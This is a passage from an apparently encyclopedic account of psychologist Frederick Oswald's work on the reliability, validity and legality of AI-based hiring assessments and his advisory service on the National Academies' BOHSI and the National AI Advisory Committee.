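Oswald returned to the fourth criterion with the psychologists Andrew Speer and Dan Putka in *Reliability Evidence for AI-Based Scores in Organizational Contexts* (2025). They distinguish scores that represent a construct, such as social effectiveness, from those that represent a behavior or event, such as the probability that an employee will leave. They apply lessons from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, to both.

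Computer scoring can look more reliable than it is, because a fixed program will usually give the same transcript the same score every time. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes a stricter check, which compares scores from two equivalent testings. For an interview, that means bringing the applicant back and asking comparable questions. The applicant will tell different stories, and the speech recognition software may make different errors. Retraining the model on a different sample can also change scores. If it raises an employee's estimated risk of leaving from 20% to 60%, the score reflects the sample more than the employee.

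*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* provides some realistic figures. The automated scores had an average test-retest reliability of 0.72 and, across five samples from organizations, an average correlation of 0.24 with the outcomes they were meant to predict. Suppose that the true correlation between the skills and job performance is 0.40, and that supervisors' ratings of performance have a reliability of 0.49, as in the earlier call-center example. The expected correlation is then:

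observed correlation = 0.40 × √(0.72 × 0.49) = 0.24

If the interview scores had a reliability of only 0.36, the observed correlation would fall to 0.17. Raising their reliability to 0.90 would increase it only to 0.27, because the supervisors' ratings would still be just as unreliable. An employer who wants better evidence about an AI tool may therefore gain more by making supervisors' ratings more reliable than by buying a more consistent program.

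Newer models can score written answers very consistently. *Generative AI Scoring of Constructed Responses* (2026), a SIOP conference paper, reported test-retest reliability above 0.90 and agreement comparable to that of trained human raters. But the study was not about hiring, and rescoring the same answers is an easier test than interviewing the same person again.

### The evidence for machine learning

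The best answer to the 2021 paper is a review by Michael Campion, a management professor at Purdue University. He drew on nearly 20 studies published since 2016 and concluded that the evidence was good enough to support machine learning in personnel selection. Machine scores agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, with a correlation of roughly 0.60. They predicted job performance about as well as tests of mental ability, with correlations of around 0.20 before correction for error and 0.40 after. None of the studies found that machine learning increased adverse impact, and some found a slight reduction.

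He also rejected the claim that nobody can understand these tools. A manager can inspect the words and phrases that a program scores, and statistical methods can estimate how much each feature contributes, even in a neural network. One program measured leadership partly through words such as "board" and "military" in applicants' accounts of their achievements. An employer can use such a list to spot an absurd predictor, but not to determine whether "military" measures leadership or only identifies veterans.

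Knowing what a score measures remains difficult. In the study of automated video interviews, scores correlated on average 0.66 with other measures of the same competency and 0.58 with measures of different ones. The scores may therefore reflect a general impression of the applicant more than separate skills. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with a chatbot that interviewed 130 students and 88 working adults. Adding its machine-derived personality scores to a questionnaire improved predictions of helpful behavior at work, but the scores did not separate the traits well. Participants also gave shorter answers than people in an earlier study had given human interviewers.

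Campion differs most from Tippins and colleagues (2021) over the burden of proof. When past hiring data show differences between groups, Campion would presume that the data are unbiased until someone shows otherwise. Tippins and colleagues expect developers to produce the evidence. Campion writes that machine learning is incapable of subjectivity but acknowledges that a model trained on biased data will reproduce the bias. Since many of these models learn from human ratings, consistent scoring is a weak reason to presume fairness.

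Their practical advice is more similar than their conclusions suggest. Campion warns employers not to assume that a generic product is accurate, and reports that there is almost no independent research on the widely sold tools that match candidates to jobs. Most of his favorable evidence comes from tools covered by published research. He also cites a single study, which he co-wrote, in which machine scoring both improved prediction and reduced adverse impact. An employer can reasonably conclude that machine learning can meet the profession's standards and still ask a vendor to show that its own product does.

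Oswald is co-principal investigator of a four-year project on how AI affects recruiting, screening and hiring. The National Science Foundation funds the project, and the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich of New York University leads it. In *New NSF grant to fund study of how AI affects hiring process*, McCaig quoted Oswald as asking how organizations that buy AI-based assessments can know that the assessments are fair and select effective employees. The article announced the grant and contained no findings.

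He also chaired the committee for Pengda Wang's master's thesis at Rice, on the reliability and validity of personality ratings by generative AI. Wang's publication list shows that Oswald was not an author of the chatbot interview study, but the two wrote together on simulating personalities with AI, generating artificial data for psychological assessment, and whether language models judge people by stereotype. In the stereotype study, a 2024 conference paper, all four models they tested sometimes relied on how well a description fit a stereotype when they should have used the stated probabilities. A model that screened resumes this way could favor applicants who merely resemble the people who usually hold the job.

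### The legal duty to validate

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes no exception for AI. If a hiring procedure has a disparate impact, the legal term for adverse impact, the employer must show that the procedure is "job related" and consistent with business necessity. In 2019 the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors said it would require validation of any AI-based procedure with adverse impact, however sophisticated the technology. *Navigating the Open Seas of AI-Based Hiring Technologies*, a 2024 discussion by Wu, Courey and colleagues including Oswald, Tippins and McPhail, repeated that AI-based assessments must comply with anti-discrimination law.

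Federal enforcement has since weakened. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1965 order that gave the contractor office its authority over race and sex discrimination. In an executive order signed on April 23, 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, he told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. He also told the attorney general and the EEOC chair to review pending cases that relied on it.

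An executive order cannot amend Title VII, so applicants can still sue. But they are in a weaker position than the government because they seldom know how many people in each group applied and how many the company hired. Campion submitted his review two months after the April order, but it does not mention the order and describes the federal duty to show job-relatedness as unchanged. He was surprised by how few court cases had involved machine learning.

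States and cities have also added rules. New York City requires an annual independent bias audit for tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion in hiring. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, but its legislature later postponed the start date. According to Campion, the New York audit reports the demographics of the people who pass and fail. These figures can reveal adverse impact, but they don't measure whether a tool predicts performance. Selecting people at random from a large applicant pool would produce an excellent report. Campion also suggests that an employer whose figures show group differences may do best to keep a human involved in the decision to avoid having to report the figures.

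## Advising the US government on AI and work

Oswald has advised the US government on AI mainly through two bodies. From 2020 to 2025 he chaired the Board on Human-Systems Integration (BOHSI) at the National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science. He was also a member of NAIAC from 2022 to 2025. Both bodies publish as groups, so their documents are weak evidence of what any one member thinks.

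### Human-systems integration

BOHSI examines how people and organizations work with technology, and advises on the research needed to design technology that suits its users. Oswald became its chair after more than four years on the board. APS reported that the board's projects at the time dealt with how the Air Force manages its personnel, the Federal Aviation Administration's cybersecurity staff, and ways to improve patient care by supporting clinicians' well-being.

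In a statement on his new post, Oswald asked how AI would continue to affect "the workforce, human-machine teams, and the nature of work". He also asked how to reduce human error in space flight, medicine and nuclear power, and how to improve home health care for an aging population.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) covered the state of research on teams in which people and AI share a task and depend on each other, and the research still needed. Oswald chaired BOHSI when the report came out but was not one of its 11 authors. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, chaired the committee that wrote it, and she and one other author also sat on BOHSI. Endsley works on how people keep track of a changing situation, and another author, John Lee, studies trust in automation. Both matter to a pilot who has to take over from an autopilot. She needs to know what the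 aircraft has been doing, and she has to trust the autopilot enough to use it, but not so much that she stops checking it.

Such teams also matter for personnel selection. If software drafts a call-center worker's replies, the job depends less on typing and more on noticing when a draft is wrong. An employer who still uses the old job analysis will test applicants for the wrong skill.

Oswald also spoke to the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). He presented on December 7, 2022, the same day as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

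### How NAIAC worked

Congress provided for NAIAC in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The committee's subjects included American competitiveness, the state of AI science, and legal rights. On work, Congress wanted advice about using AI to train workers, the possible effects of technology displacing workers, and training for people who face barriers to employment.

The government received 487 nominations for the committee and its law enforcement subcommittee by the October 2021 deadline, according to NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023). In April 2022 the Department of Commerce appointed 27 people to the committee for three-year terms. The appointees listed in Carnegie Mellon University's *Krishnan appointed to the National AI Advisory Committee* include executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, a union official, and researchers in law,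 computer science and philosophy. Judging by the committee's published biographies, Oswald was the only I-O psychologist. In Carle's *AI Updates*, an article for SIOP, he called it a privilege to represent his field in advising on AI that is "inclusive, fair, effective, and legal".

Committee members were unpaid. They had to disclose their finances and stay out of matters in which they had a financial interest. They could advise the president and the White House but could not make rules or spend public money. Members who mentioned the committee when speaking for themselves had to say that the views were their own.

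MeriTalk reported that the committee's chair, Miriam Vogel, announced five working groups at the first meeting on May 4, 2022, covering trustworthy AI, research and development, the US workforce, competitiveness, and international cooperation. Each member joined two, except Vogel and the vice chair, who belonged to all five. Oswald's were trustworthy AI and the workforce, the two closest to his research. Christina Montgomery of IBM was the only other member with the same pair.

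The workforce group included people with different stakes in workplace software. Amanda Ballantyne directed the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, and Sayan Chakraborty was co-president of Workday, which sells human resources software to employers. Groups like this one drafted material for the whole committee to debate.

### Better data on jobs

The first report, published in May 2023, contained 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. NAIAC presented them as the full committee's consensus but added that the text did not necessarily represent each member's complete opinion.

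One objective was to modernize federal labor market data. The committee cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that by 2030, machines could do at least a third of the activities in about 60% of jobs. If all jobs were equally common, that would amount to at least 20% of all work activities (0.60 × 1/3), with many jobs changing and some disappearing.

Federal labor statistics come largely from surveys and often describe the national economy. They are less useful to a Houston call-center worker who loses her job to a chatbot and wants to know which local employers need her other skills. NAIAC therefore advised the Department of Labor to produce faster and more local data, pay more attention to gig workers, and publish the skills people would need to recover from losing a job. It urged the department to keep asking for more money, noting that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had requested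 $673.4 million for 2023, up from $587 million. It also wanted privacy rules as strict as those of the Census Bureau, which may use the information it collects only for statistics.

The committee tied this advice to skills-based hiring, in which employers look at what applicants can do rather than whether they have a degree. Maryland, Colorado and Utah had already moved toward this for state jobs. Better data could show the Houston worker which skills employers want, but an employer would still need a job analysis and a valid test before hiring her for those skills. Both matter more when employers drop degree requirements, because they can no longer use a diploma as a rough substitute.

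### Staffing the government for AI

The second objective on work was a federal workforce that understands AI. One agency had told government auditors in 2021 that it had more than 2,000 unfilled jobs requiring digital skills. NAIAC blamed salaries below those of private companies, slow hiring and security clearance, and a lack of training for existing staff. It proposed five actions:

1. Draw up an overall plan for training new staff, retraining current staff and bringing in experts for short periods.
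2. Found a digital service academy, modeled on the military academies, with a first class of 500 students who would repay their education with five years in government. Existing colleges would train others on similar terms.
3. Create AI career paths in the civil service, including jobs for ethicists and social scientists, and offer current employees courses on what AI can and cannot do.
4. Expand programs that bring technologists into government temporarily, perhaps with a reserve corps whose members would work up to 38 days a year.
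5. Make it easier for foreign AI experts to come and stay, since more than half of the US AI workforce was born abroad.

The academy would have taken years to produce its first graduates, so the temporary programs and immigration changes were better suited to an immediate shortage. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier federal advisory body, had already proposed both the academy and the reserve corps. NAIAC's main addition was to insist on social science, ethics and public administration alongside engineering.

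The report's advice on trustworthy AI, the subject of Oswald's other group, also touched on hiring. Civil rights agencies investigating a biased hiring tool often can't see what data a company used or how the tool affected different groups. NAIAC supported at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department, whose program on civil rights and AI then listed one attorney. It also suggested looking into whether the department needed more power to demand company records, which could include applicant numbers and evidence of a tool's validity.

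Ten members, not including Oswald, added personal statements to the report, some of them jointly. In a joint statement, Ballantyne, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan and Frank Pasquale wrote that the committee should have built its work on civil and human rights. They wanted new protections for workers, especially low-paid ones, whom algorithms increasingly hire, monitor and fire. All four served with Oswald on at least one of his working groups, but his absence from their statement doesn't show that he disagreed.

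### What the White House adopted

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) matched parts of it with the committee's advice. One part directed officials to identify where the federal government most needed AI talent and how to hire it faster. Another directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to review immigration rules and make any changes needed to modernize immigration routes for AI experts and startup founders.

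These steps were more modest than the recommendations. The passages that NAIAC quoted did not establish an academy, and an executive order could not raise the annual limit on skilled-worker visas because Congress sets it. The matches do not include modernizing labor market data, and neither does the one-page summary NAIAC's *Impact* (2024). The matches do include the rights-based approach of the four dissenting members, because the order made commitments on civil rights and worker participation.

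The comparison comes from the committee itself and cannot show that its advice caused the order, especially where other advisers had proposed similar things. Any influence the committee had was also partly short-lived, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Older workers, AI literacy and hiring tools

NAIAC reorganized after its first report and made "AI in Work and the Workforce" one of its new areas, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, staffs the committee. NAIAC then published shorter papers, several about workers.

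In October 2023 the committee called for a national effort to help adults who need a second chance to gain skills. One reason was evidence that generative AI improves the writing of average performers, perhaps enough to close the gap with the best. If it does, employers will also have to rethink their tests, because a writing test taken without AI would be worse at predicting performance in a job done with AI. A month later the committee recommended a national AI literacy campaign, with formal courses and public events.

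NAIAC's *National Campaign on Lifelong AI Career Success* (2023) dealt with older workers, who employers often assume are slow to learn new skills. The committee wanted the government to challenge such assumptions and work with companies to create routes into AI careers for older workers, veterans and caregivers. In August 2024 its workforce group held a panel on how workers could make a fair transition to an economy with more AI. NAIAC's *Agenda* (2024) for the event emphasized dignified jobs and the chance to move between them.

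On July 10, 2024, Oswald was one of six members at an online session closer to his own research. NAIAC's *Listening Session Minutes* (2024) summarize the proposals of five invited speakers. Susan Scott Parker, an adviser on disability and business, wanted federal agencies to jointly test AI hiring products and suggested "buyer beware" warnings until regulations were ready. Maria Town of the American Association of People with Disabilities asked developers to include disabled people in their training data while protecting their privacy.

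Amalea Smirniotopoulos of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund argued for choosing less discriminatory AI models even if they were marginally less effective. In hiring, the loss in job performance could be small. If the employer in the earlier example, who hires the top tenth of applicants, used a test whose correlation with job performance was 0.22 instead of 0.24, the expected advantage of the people hired would fall only from 0.42 to 0.39 standard deviations. A larger loss of validity would be harder to justify, and an employer needs validity evidence for both tests to judge the trade-off.

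The members then asked how to compare AI tools with the methods they replace when nobody has good data on the older methods. In hiring, for example, a company that never checked how well its managers' interviews predicted performance can't tell whether an AI interview is an improvement. Members also asked how government purchasing rules could promote fair hiring tools. The minutes do not identify who asked each question, so it is unclear which, if any, were Oswald's.

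In a public comment, Bill Turner, a technology executive, wrote that many IT executives he had worked with pasted the job description into their resumes and adjusted it to fit, to get around screening software. A program that rewards matching words would rank these applicants highly regardless of their ability.

### Committee positions and Oswald's own words

In October 2023, NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) stated that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits. The statement concerned priorities and did not dismiss the danger. In the same month, NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) listed threats to jobs, privacy, civil liberties and global security. The committee published both texts collectively, and neither establishes how likely Oswald thinks a catastrophe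 is.

Oswald's recorded comments on AI policy are brief. In early 2024 Rice joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 organizations assembled by NIST. In *Rice joins new federal AI Safety Institute Consortium* (Hsia, 2024), Oswald said he had recommended Rice's Ken Kennedy Institute to NIST, and he praised the institute's commitment to "safe and trustworthy AI technologies". Oswald was himself a Rice professor, and his comment shows support for the consortium's general aim but not for any particular safety rule. At about the same time, Rice's leaders made him chair of a new committee on how AI affected the university's teaching, research and operations.

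After a House committee approved the Workforce for AI Trust Act, a bill to train specialists in building trustworthy AI, Rice University also offered Oswald to journalists as an expert on it. *Rice expert available to discuss House bill on workforce and AI* describes his qualifications but includes no opinion from him, so it is not evidence that he endorsed the bill.

### The committee after 2025

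NAIAC tried to continue its work under the new administration. On January 28, 2025, eight days after President Trump took office, it approved a draft report on ten priorities for AI policy, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). FedScoop reported that the priorities included the workforce, education and AI literacy. Vogel praised the administration for addressing AI so early, and the committee hoped to open a dialogue with the president's AI advisers.

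The original members' three-year terms ended that spring. The Secretary of Commerce could have reappointed them for a second term, but Oswald's service ended in 2025. By July 2026 the committee still existed in law but had no meetings scheduled, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*. NIST was still accepting nominations and gave out the list of current members only on request. It expected that members might advise on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, with innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security as possible topics. The 2020 Act also requires the committee to advise on the workforce.

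The safety consortium that Rice joined is now called the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and NIST has invited new members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Congress may also revise the National AI Initiative Act, NAIAC's legal basis. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that January, listed the act's reauthorization among the legislation the committee would consider.
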